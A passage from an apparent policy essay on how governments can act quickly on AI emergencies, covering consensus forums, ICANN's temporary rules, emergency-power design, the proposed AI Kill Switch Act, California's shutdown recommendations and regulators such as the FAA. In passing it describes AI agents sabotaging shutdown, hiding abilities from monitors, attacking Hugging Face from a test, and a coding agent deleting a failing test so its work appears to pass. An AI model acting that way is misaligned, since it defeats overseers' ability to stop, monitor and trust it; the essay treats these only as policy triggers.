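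| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | A decision to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the other reports describe the same outcome. Experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. That decision also needs consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block it. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

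The consensus rule would have produced much the same result with only five governments, if Russia and the United States had been among them. The number of participants therefore isn't the main problem. In Tsebelis's terms, most of the other 126 members add no constraint, because they would accept anything those two would.

Supporters of a treaty can avoid the veto by negotiating outside the forum, as campaigners did over landmines in the 1990s. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately in October 1996, and 122 of them signed a ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. A coalition could probably write an AI treaty just as quickly, but without the United States and China it would not bind the countries where companies develop most leading systems.

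### Five months after Chernobyl

Consensus can also be fast. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other organises emergency assistance.

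These were consensus agreements among Cold War rivals, with experts from dozens of countries at the drafting table. A few features made them easier than the weapons talks:

- The agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the drafters already had a text to work from.
- The conventions required governments to share information and help one another, but did not restrict anyone's reactors.
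- The notification convention needed only three countries' consent to take effect. It entered into force on 27 October 1986, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, and now has 136 parties.

Because the threshold was low, a hesitant country couldn't hold up the others. The enlargement of the euro rescue fund, by contrast, had to wait for all 17 parliaments to approve it.

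Rules for running reactors safely took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it took effect in 1996. After Fukushima in 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to strengthen the convention. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

AI agreements might follow the same pattern. Governments could plausibly agree within months of a disaster to warn one another about escaped systems, since a warning would require little of them. A duty to limit what their own companies build would be much harder to agree on, however alarming the incident.

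### ICANN's fast route

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, is perhaps the best-known multistakeholder body. Companies, governments, technical experts and internet users all take part in its policymaking, which can take years. Its contracts with domain name companies include a faster procedure for making temporary rules.

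ICANN used that procedure in 2018. For years, anyone could look up the name, address and phone number of a domain's owner in a public directory called WHOIS. The EU's new data protection law, the GDPR, would make publishing much of this information unlawful from 25 May. On 17 May, ICANN's board adopted a temporary specification that let companies hide most of the personal details, and it took effect eight days later. The deadline was foreseeable, since the EU had passed the GDPR two years earlier. Domain Incite, a news site about the domain name industry, noted that ICANN had never used the procedure before.

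The procedure replaces broad agreement at the outset with several limits:

1. At least two-thirds of the board must vote for the temporary rule, as ICANN's *Legal Notice of New Temporary Specification* (2018) explains. The board must also find that immediate action is necessary to keep the domain name system stable or secure.
2. The rule must be as narrow as feasible.
3. The board must reaffirm the rule every 90 days, and it cannot last for more than a year.
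4. The board must immediately start the full policy process, so that a permanent policy can replace the temporary one.

The board reaffirmed the rule on 21 August 2018, finding that it was still necessary and narrow enough, according to ICANN's *Reaffirming the Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* (2018). By then a working group had started work on the permanent policy, using an expedited process that skipped some of the usual consultation.

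ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) gives the dates that followed.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The working group writes its recommendations and ICANN's policy council approves them | 19 July 2018 to 4 March 2019 | 7½ months |
| The board considers them and adopts most of them | 4 March to 15 May 2019 | 10 weeks |
| Staff and volunteers turn them into a policy | 15 May 2019 to 21 February 2024 | 4 years 9 months |
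| Companies prepare to comply | 21 February 2024 to 21 August 2025 | 18 months |

ICANN's permanent policy took full effect more than seven years after its temporary specification. ICANN met the specification's one-year limit only formally. Five days before the specification expired, an interim policy took effect that required companies to continue with measures consistent with it. The interim policy did not need to be renewed every 90 days, and it remained in force until August 2025.

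The stakeholders agreed on the main recommendations in under eight months, working to a firm deadline. Implementation took ICANN almost five years, after the interim policy had removed that deadline. ICANN (2024) attributes this to years of detailed work, additional recommendations in 2021 and 2022, and careful review of public comments. Community volunteers helped with implementation, so inclusion may have contributed to the delay, but ICANN was also adding to the task during that time.

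The rules for emergencies have taken even longer. Police sometimes need to know who owns a domain because someone's life is in danger. The stakeholders couldn't agree on how quickly companies should respond, and the board dropped the subject from the 2024 policy to avoid delaying everything else (ICANN, 2025). In May 2026 ICANN added a deadline of 24 hours, which a company can extend to 72 in exceptional circumstances, not including holidays. But the deadline won't apply until ICANN has a system for verifying who is asking, so eight years after the temporary rule there is still no binding time limit for urgent requests.

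Another part of the problem remains unsolved. Investigators of fraud and phishing lost routine access to the hidden data in 2018. A working group spent years producing 18 recommendations for a standard system of access, but the board declined to adopt them in March 2026. webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) reports the board's explanation that the recommendations were too interdependent to implement in part.

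The first half of ICANN's experience is encouraging for AI. A body that normally seeks broad agreement can write a temporary rule in days if its members have accepted the procedure beforehand. The difficulty is that the temporary rule may then work well enough that nobody hurries to replace it. In terms of the war-of-attrition model, ICANN's negotiators no longer lost much by waiting, while much of the harm from the delay fell on police and fraud investigators.

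### Agreements prepared before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will agree on binding international AI rules in normal conditions. The United States doesn't want to constrain its industry, and China won't accept outside inspection of its companies' models. They argue that a crisis could change this, because crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". But the opportunity soon passes, so governments do best when the institutions, experts and draft agreements are already in place.

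Their strongest example is the financial crisis of 2008. Every major economy faced failing banks at once, the causes were fairly well understood, and central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to act. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a contrasting case. Malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. An independent researcher stopped its spread that evening by buying a domain name, which needed nobody's consent. Britain later reformed its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

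A Chatham House paper recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements with modules that governments can adapt to a crisis. It also recommends that national governments prepare emergency powers with preset triggers, subject to court scrutiny. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a full draft years before governments adopted the amendment. This is good evidence that a prepared text saves time, but no sudden disaster preceded the amendment, so it offers little evidence on whether crises weaken vetoes.

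The evidence that crises make agreement easier is mixed. They did in Washington in 2008 and in Vienna in 1986. Fukushima did not, and neither did the attack on Hugging Face, four months before the weapons talks ended in their usual compromise. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that not every crisis leads to reform, but their three main cases are all well-known global crises, and a study of well-known crises will tend to miss those that changed nothing.

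Preparing a treaty in advance is also difficult because governments must negotiate the draft while their vetoes are still strong. Chatham House proposes letting governments work on a text without promising to adopt it. The voluntary nuclear guidelines of 1984 and 1985 roughly followed this approach. Russia's refusal to accept even the word "negotiate" suggests that some governments will see a draft as the first step towards an obligation and try to block that too. If they do, a smaller group could write the draft without them.

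There is little time to change draft rules in a crisis, so it matters who writes them. After 2008, institutions dominated by rich countries wrote many of the new financial rules. Developing countries had suffered from the crisis but had little influence over those rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that states left out of the negotiations had governance imposed on them. The same could happen with AI, since most countries have no leading developer and would have little to bargain with during an emergency. They would have a better chance of being heard before an emergency, when another month of discussion does not prolong an incident.

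## Can emergency powers speed up action without inviting abuse?

An emergency power moves vetoes from before an action to after it. Suppose a stop order normally needs the consent of three ministers in turn, and each takes 12 hours to decide. The AI system would run for another 36 hours. With an emergency power, the first minister could stop it after 12 hours, and the other two would decide later whether the order should stand.

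The influence the other two keep depends on what happens when they disagree. If the order lapses unless both confirm it, each still has a veto. If it continues until both agree to cancel it, the first minister needs only one ally to keep the system off indefinitely. Both laws would allow equally fast action on the first day, but the second is much easier to abuse.

### Five design choices

Anyone writing an emergency power has to make five choices.

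| Choice | What the law has to settle | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must have happened, or be about to happen | Officials treat an ordinary dispute as an emergency, or a real danger falls outside the definition |
| Who declares | Who decides that the trigger has been met | The person who declares the emergency gains power by doing so |
| Who acts | Who gives the orders | The official in charge can't reach, or doesn't understand, the system |
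| Scope | Which orders are lawful, and against whom | A fault in one product shuts down a whole company |
| Duration and review | When the power ends, and who can end it sooner | The power continues because nobody has the votes to stop it |

Letting one official invoke an emergency power alone can be acceptable if the power is narrow and expires soon. Under a 1977 US law on surface coal mining, a federal inspector can order a mine to stop work at once, without anyone's consent, if it puts the public in imminent danger. But the order covers only the dangerous operation, and it expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), reasoning that a prompt hearing afterwards can replace one beforehand when delay is dangerous.

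### Should the same person declare an emergency and use the power?

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) takes the Roman republic as a model of how to separate declaring an emergency from exercising emergency powers. The Senate called for a dictator, a consul (one of the republic's two elected heads) appointed him, and he held power for at most six months. A senator who voted for an emergency would not give the orders during it, so he had less reason to invent one.

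Article 16 of France's 1958 constitution lets the president both declare an emergency and exercise the extra powers. The president must first consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers of parliament and the Constitutional Council, but then decides alone. De Gaulle invoked the article on 23 April 1961, after a group of generals seized Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until 29 September.

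Dividing the jobs helps only if the two sides are independent of each other. Parliament was the check on the Hungarian government's rule by decree in 2020, but the governing party controlled parliament, so the government had, in Tsebelis's terms, absorbed the check.

For AI, a technical body that investigates incidents could declare the emergency and a minister could give the order. That adds one approval before anyone acts, which a government has time for if the system will take three days to do its damage, but probably not if it will take six hours. In the faster case, the minister could act first, and the order would lapse unless the technical body confirmed it within a day.

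Ferejohn and Pasquino also observe that rich democracies have rarely used their constitutional emergency powers since the Second World War. These countries usually pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers for a particular kind of danger, as England did with the public health law behind its first lockdown. The American proposals for stopping AI systems take the same approach.

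### Making each renewal harder to win

In *The Emergency Constitution*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman (2004) accepts that the executive must act first and focuses on what happens afterwards. He proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which each extension of an emergency needs more votes than the last.

| Stage | Votes needed to continue | Smallest group that can end it, if 100 legislators vote |
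|---|---|---|
| Until the legislature can meet and vote | None | – |
| The next two months | A majority | 50 |
| The two months after that | 60% | 41 |
| Another two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every later period of two months | 80% | 21 |

The escalator starts with no veto points and adds blocking power as the need for speed fades. It also makes emergency powers expire by default, so deadlock ends them instead of prolonging them.

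Ackerman's proposal to require a larger legislative majority each time emergency powers are renewed would work too slowly to matter for most stop orders, which should be over within days. It suits temporary rules better, though a small minority could then end a rule that was still needed. If a legislature had suspended a dangerous kind of AI agent for six months, the developers would have to persuade only 21 of its 100 members to vote against renewal to bring the agents back. Ackerman was writing about detaining suspects, where the main fear is that the power lasts too long, but ending an AI restriction too soon could be just as harmful.

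South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts up to 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months, and any later extension needs 60% of the Assembly. But in March 2020 the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister renew it month by month. It lasted just over two years, and the constitution's voting requirements never applied. The constitution's limits on emergencies work only if officials can't get the powers they want more easily under another law.

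### Do legal limits hold?

In *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule (2011) argue that officials will nearly always find a way around legal limits. In their account, legislators can't foresee the next crisis, so they write emergency laws in vague terms. When the crisis comes, the executive has the information and can act at once. Judges and legislators know they lack both that information and that speed, so they mostly defer. Law therefore does little to restrain a president in an emergency.

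Posner and Vermeule argue that politics still constrains presidents, who need votes, popularity and the cooperation of people who could slow them down. A president nobody trusts struggles to get anything done, so presidents may limit themselves, for instance by appointing opponents to important posts or publishing the evidence for a decision. On this view, a good emergency power makes misuse visible and leaves the punishment to politics.

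The argument is strongest for the first days of a crisis. After that, courts sometimes do stop a president. Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, and he returned the mills to their owners. A defender of Posner and Vermeule could reply that the judges took little political risk because Truman was very unpopular by then. Even so, 55 days is a reasonable guide to how long a wrongful AI shutdown might last if the only remedy were a court case that everyone treated as urgent.

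Cross-country evidence gives some reason to think the written rules matter. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) scored these provisions by how many advantages they give the executive, based on factors such as who may declare an emergency and which extra powers follow. They then compared deaths from natural disasters, adjusting for each disaster's severity.

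Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, since such powers are meant to save lives. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that human rights suffered more after a disaster where a state of emergency was easier to declare.

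This doesn't show that strong emergency powers kill people. Most earthquake deaths happen within minutes, before anyone can declare an emergency, and depend largely on how well houses are built. Countries with unstable politics may both write stronger powers into their constitutions and enforce building codes badly. The study also measures what constitutions allow, but governments often rely on other laws, as South Africa did. Still, the study gives no sign that stronger powers save lives, which should trouble anyone who claims that a stronger executive would do so in an AI emergency.

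### How the National Emergencies Act lost its main check

In 1976 the US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to control a power that presidents had used for decades with little supervision. The president can still declare a national emergency alone, which unlocks special powers in many other statutes. But the president must name the statutes, and the emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The main check was Congress's power to end any emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

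Seven years later, the Supreme Court removed that check in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). It held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

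Congress could once end a president's emergency powers with ordinary majorities, but the president can now veto that decision. The president can continue an emergency by signing a renewal each year. Overriding a veto to end it takes up to 290 representatives and 67 senators.

President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border shows how much this matters. He declared it on 15 February 2019, after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted for a border wall. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Under the original Act, the emergency would have ended on 14 March, after 27 days. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. The emergency lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by law in April 2023, but Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to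 let the emergency expire a month later.

By early 2026 about 50 US national emergencies were in force, the oldest dating from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Most of them support economic sanctions, and few members of Congress would want them all to end, so the number is a poor measure of abuse. It does show that annual renewal is a weak limit when the same person uses and renews the power.

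Courts can still rule that a president has exceeded their emergency powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court decided that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorise tariffs. Trump had begun using the act to impose them about a year earlier, and importers had been paying them since.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, so its drafters finished this version before they could have known about the attack. That may explain why it fits the incident so poorly.

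The Homeland Security Secretary could give an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of four events would count, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
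- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- control is lost, which includes any case in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader than that because three of the four listed events require no harm, but it is also narrower because the incident must already have happened. A Secretary with excellent evidence that a model would attack a power station tomorrow could not order a shutdown today unless the model had already done something on the list.

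The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, but only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack began inside a test and used a model OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults), which it defines as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could try to argue that agents on the public internet were no longer being tested. But the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The unreleased model also had no earnings to count toward the $500 million threshold.

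The Secretary must act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom can block the order. There is no separate emergency declaration, so the Secretary decides both whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, much as a French president does under Article 16.

All formal review comes after the order is issued. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline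 for the report and gives Congress no vote.

The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a wrongful shutdown would cost it roughly $10 million in sales in the first week, and about $250 million if the court took six months. A short deadline for judicial review would therefore protect companies far more than the right to ask the Secretary twice.

The bill's penalties are weakest against the largest developers. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from its model could pay the maximum fine every day and still take in more than it lost. The Secretary also has to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine. To force a company to obey, the government could ask the Attorney General to sue. That would involve a judge before the shutdown, so a company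 willing to resist could add a second veto player to the one the bill provides for.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026 California published proposals from a four-person panel that Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed two months earlier. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop plans for containing and shutting down their models, independent experts would verify the plans, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

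California's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The federal bill has no such condition, so the Secretary could override a company already dealing with the problem. California would let the developer act first, since the developer usually knows best how to stop the system safely. OpenAI began stopping its test runs within six hours of the alert on 19 July, so California would probably have had no reason to intervene.

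A company can avoid refusing a shutdown request, though, by promising to look into it. Legislators could set a deadline, so that leaving the system running after, say, six hours would count as a refusal. They could make the deadline shorter if people were in immediate danger.

The panel would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from the federal bill's 15 days to 48 hours. The longer deadline makes little sense for an emergency power, because an official can sign an order in an hour but may not learn of the incident for two weeks.

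| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred outside testing | An emergency in which the company refuses to contain a dangerous system |
| Who declares | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two officials | The state, through an official whom the legislature would have to name |
| Who acts | The same Secretary orders and the company carries out the shutdown | The state orders and the company carries out the shutdown |
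| Scope | Any proportionate step, from suspending one account to a full shutdown, against companies with at least $500 million in revenue from the system | An immediate shutdown, with limits for the legislature to write |
| Duration and review | No expiry date, and court review only afterwards | For the legislature to write, including whether a judge must approve |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | No bill yet |

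Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the panel's detailed guidance on shutdown powers. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority" when he takes office in January. One non-profit wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

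A state power could reach much of the industry. California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). But Congress could narrow that power. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding incident-reporting obligations, which could block the 48-hour deadline. One of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a revision that would leave in place state laws that are more protective.

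If both proposals became law, either government could stop the same model without the other's consent. Sah and Stiglitz call this kind of arrangement a polyarchy. It would make governments less likely to miss a necessary stop and more likely to order a wrongful one. That trade-off might be worthwhile for pauses of a few hours, but not for shutdowns that last until an appeals court rules.

### The case against shutdown powers

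Legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fear of AI catastrophe may make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Because this fear is so widespread, an official who shut down a model on thin evidence might be popular.

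Klaassen and Frazier object that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal bill answers the first question, but its trigger supports their complaint because AI systems often pursue goals that nobody intended. A coding agent arguably does this when it deletes a failing test so that its work appears to pass. Under a literal reading of the bill, the Secretary could then issue an order against a product with millions of users.

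The bill's defenders can point out that any order must be proportionate to the incident, and that a precise list would probably have left out most of what the agents did in July. But the first safeguard depends on a court, which would rule only after the order was issued, and the second argument justifies less flexibility than the bill allows. Congress could require evidence that a system is running on computers without their owner's permission, has resisted a shutdown, or is causing or about to cause serious harm. That would make the powers harder to use for trivial faults and easier to use for imminent attacks, where the present text is too strict.

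Political misuse is harder to prevent. Stan notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The Secretary, the director of the cybersecurity agency and the two officials whom the Secretary must consult all work for the president, who can dismiss them, so in practice they amount to one veto player. A president who wanted to punish a company could shut down its main product for weeks, and the company might lose customers even if it later won in court. A president friendly with a developer could simply never use the power.

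Refusing to create the power might not prevent this, because the government already has others. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was an export control from the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu argues that the government should have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). An order is easier to contest under a law with a defined trigger and a named court than under an export rule written for another purpose. But the bill wouldn't remove the older powers, so an official who disliked its limits could keep using export controls, much as South Africa's government used its disaster law.

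Requiring independent confirmation would be a better protection. The Secretary could still act at once, but each order would lapse unless a technical body outside the president's control confirmed it within 24 hours. The Secretary could not then keep a company shut down for political reasons unless that body agreed. Making such a body truly independent of an American president is difficult, both legally and politically. A judge on call could confirm the orders instead, but would understand the technology less well.

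A sudden shutdown could also harm a system's users and their customers. A hospital might be using the model to sort urgent cases, and a bank to detect fraud. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and options such as slowing a system down or switching users to an earlier version, but only when writing the general rules for companies. For an emergency order, the company need only warn users "to the extent practicable".

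Defenders of the bill can fairly reply that it lets the Secretary issue orders short of a full shutdown, such as suspending the responsible account, and that leaving a dangerous system running may harm the same hospital. These points would be more reassuring if the bill required the narrowest order that would work, and required companies to test beforehand whether their most dependent customers could manage without the model for a day.

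The head of Hugging Face, which was attacked in July, has not endorsed the bill. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that he wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents instead. Reporting alone would not stop attacks, but it would help victims find out who is attacking them. Hugging Face did not find out until a week after the attack had ended. The bill moves away from public reporting by exempting the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws.

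Some secrecy is reasonable, since an incident report may describe a weakness that others could exploit. But if Posner and Vermeule are right that politics restrains officials better than law does, the public must be able to see what officials did. A Secretary who ignored a dangerous model, or shut one down for a bad reason, would have less to fear from voters who never saw the report.

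## When does delegation to a regulator save time?

Delegation to a regulator permanently reduces the number of approvals a decision needs, whereas emergency powers do so only temporarily. The legislature passes a mandate, which is a law setting out what the regulator may decide and on what grounds. That law has to get past every veto point in the legislature, but the regulator can then make decisions under it without another legislative vote. American bank regulators could guarantee uninsured deposits over a weekend in 2023 because Congress had passed their mandate in 1991. Similarly, the European Commission can now ask a company to withdraw an AI model without going back to the European Parliament.

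The time delegation saves depends on how many decisions the regulator makes. Suppose a mandate takes 24 months to pass, the regulator needs 18 more to start work, and each of its decisions then takes 6 months. Suppose also that, without delegation, each decision would need its own law, which would take 20 months to pass. For *n* decisions made one after another, delegation takes 42 + 6*n* months and separate laws take 20*n*. Both take 60 months for three decisions, and delegation saves 14 months on each decision after that. If the regulator could start work on the day the mandate passed, delegation would be faster from the second decision on.

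These figures are invented, and real regulators can be much slower. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office examined 16 American rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. The Environmental Protection Agency took much longer to ban asbestos. It started work in 1979, under a 1976 law on toxic chemicals, and issued a ban in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options. Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and the agency finally banned the last type of asbestos in use in 2024.

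### A divided legislature and a free regulator

Tsebelis infers from his theory that regulators have more freedom when many veto players would have to agree to overrule them. In the earlier example with veto players at 3, 5 and 8, a regulator that prefers a protection level of 7 can set it at 7, because the player at 8 would refuse to let the players at 3 and 5 lower it. If the player at 5 could legislate alone, any level except 5 would be open to reversal.

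The deadlock that makes an AI law hard to pass would therefore protect an AI regulator once it had a mandate. It would protect the regulator's bad decisions as well as its good ones. If the regulator grew too close to the industry and lowered protection to 3, the player at 3 could stop the others from raising it again.

Legislators may refuse to delegate much because they foresee "drift", in which an agency pursues its own aims or the president's. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) compares Congress to a manufacturer deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can write a detailed law, which takes time and knowledge that committees may lack, or it can delegate and risk drift. Epstein and O'Halloran scored 257 major postwar laws by how many of their provisions gave authority to the executive, then lowered the score for constraints such as deadlines and reporting duties.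 Agencies got more discretion on technically complex subjects and less when one party held the presidency and the other controlled Congress.

The sample contains only laws that passed, so it can't show how many mandates failed because legislators didn't trust the agency. But the finding matters for AI in 2027. Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and President Trump stays in office. AI is highly technical, which favours a broad mandate, but divided government favours a narrow one with many conditions.

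### Control through procedure

A legislature that can't easily overrule a regulator can still dictate the procedures the regulator must follow. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) argue that this often works better than punishing a regulator after it has acted. A regulator that must publish its plans, take comments and explain its evidence can't present legislators with a finished decision, because anyone who dislikes the plan has time to complain to Congress first.

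Procedures can also favour one side from the start, most simply by putting the burden of proof on the other. McCubbins and colleagues contrast two American laws. A drug company has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the 1976 chemicals law made the government prove that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. Few new drugs reached the market without extensive testing, and the government restricted hardly any chemicals.

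Much of this control works by slowing the agency down, which is a problem when an incident moves fast. A month-long comment period lets hospitals explain why they need an AI system, but a dangerous system can keep running for that month. A legislature that wants a regulator to act within a day has to give up most of these procedures and rely on narrower powers, later review or both.

### Three days in March 2019

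The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how slow a regulator can be even when it needs nobody's consent. The head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ban an aircraft immediately if an emergency threatens air safety. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. It was the second crash of a nearly new MAX in under five months.

| Date (March 2019) | Regulator | Decision |
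|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China | Orders its airlines to stop flying the MAX by 6 p.m. |
| 12 March | European Union | Suspends MAX flights in Europe |
| 12 March | United States | Finds "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Ban MAX flights |

China grounded the aircraft because both crashes had happened shortly after take-off. The FAA wanted more evidence that the crashes had a common cause, and changed its mind after receiving better satellite data on the flight path and evidence from the wreckage. Meanwhile, Boeing's chief executive had called President Trump to vouch for the aircraft, and Trump himself announced the American ban. Even an official with sole legal authority may wait for better data, or for a sign that the president won't object.

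No MAX crashed between 10 and 13 March, so those three days did no harm. The harmful delay was the 132 days between the two crashes. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had already told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault. The FAA was the only decision-maker, and it badly misjudged the risk when it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

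The FAA's dependence on Boeing's knowledge was part of the trouble. It had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of these employees. The arrangement saved the FAA from hiring hundreds more engineers, but left it poorly placed to challenge the company. A regulator that lacks expertise can end up favouring the industry much as a captured one would, even if nobody intends it.

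The other regulators made up for some of this because they were free to disagree. Suppose each of four regulators has a 40% chance of grounding a dangerous aircraft on the first day's evidence. If they judge independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will act (1 − 0.6⁴). If three of them always follow the fourth, the chance stays at 40%. Regulators had usually deferred to the country that certified an aircraft, but China broke with that practice by grounding this one first. Its decision put pressure on the FAA, which was defending the aircraft even though most of the world had stopped flying it by 13 March.

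The same independence made it harder to return the aircraft to service. The United States cleared the MAX in November 2020, Europe in January 2021 and China only in December 2021, so an airline that wanted to fly it on international routes needed approval from several regulators.

Independent regulators would help most with AI products sold around the world. If US regulators hesitated over a dangerous chatbot, EU regulators could still remove it from the European market, and customers elsewhere would notice. But an AI agent can attack a country without being on sale there, so a market ban would protect a country less than an aviation regulator's control of its airspace does.

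### Emergency directives and interim final rules

The cybersecurity emergency directive is the faster of two American procedures that let agencies act before the usual consultation. Since 2015, the Homeland Security Secretary has been able to order civilian federal agencies to protect their computer systems against a substantial threat to an agency's information security, whether known or reasonably suspected. The order must use the least intrusive means possible and last no longer than necessary.

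On Sunday 13 December 2020, news broke that hackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told agencies that night to disconnect Orion immediately and report back by noon on Monday. In January 2024 the same agency gave them about two days to disconnect vulnerable products made by Ivanti, another software company.

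These directives are quick partly because the government is giving orders to itself. They don't apply to private companies, the armed forces or intelligence agencies, so nobody outside government has property to defend or a right to a hearing. The Secretary could probably tell civilian agencies to stop using a dangerous AI model by the next morning, but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else. Detection was also a problem in 2020, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The 2020 hackers had been inside some of the networks for months.

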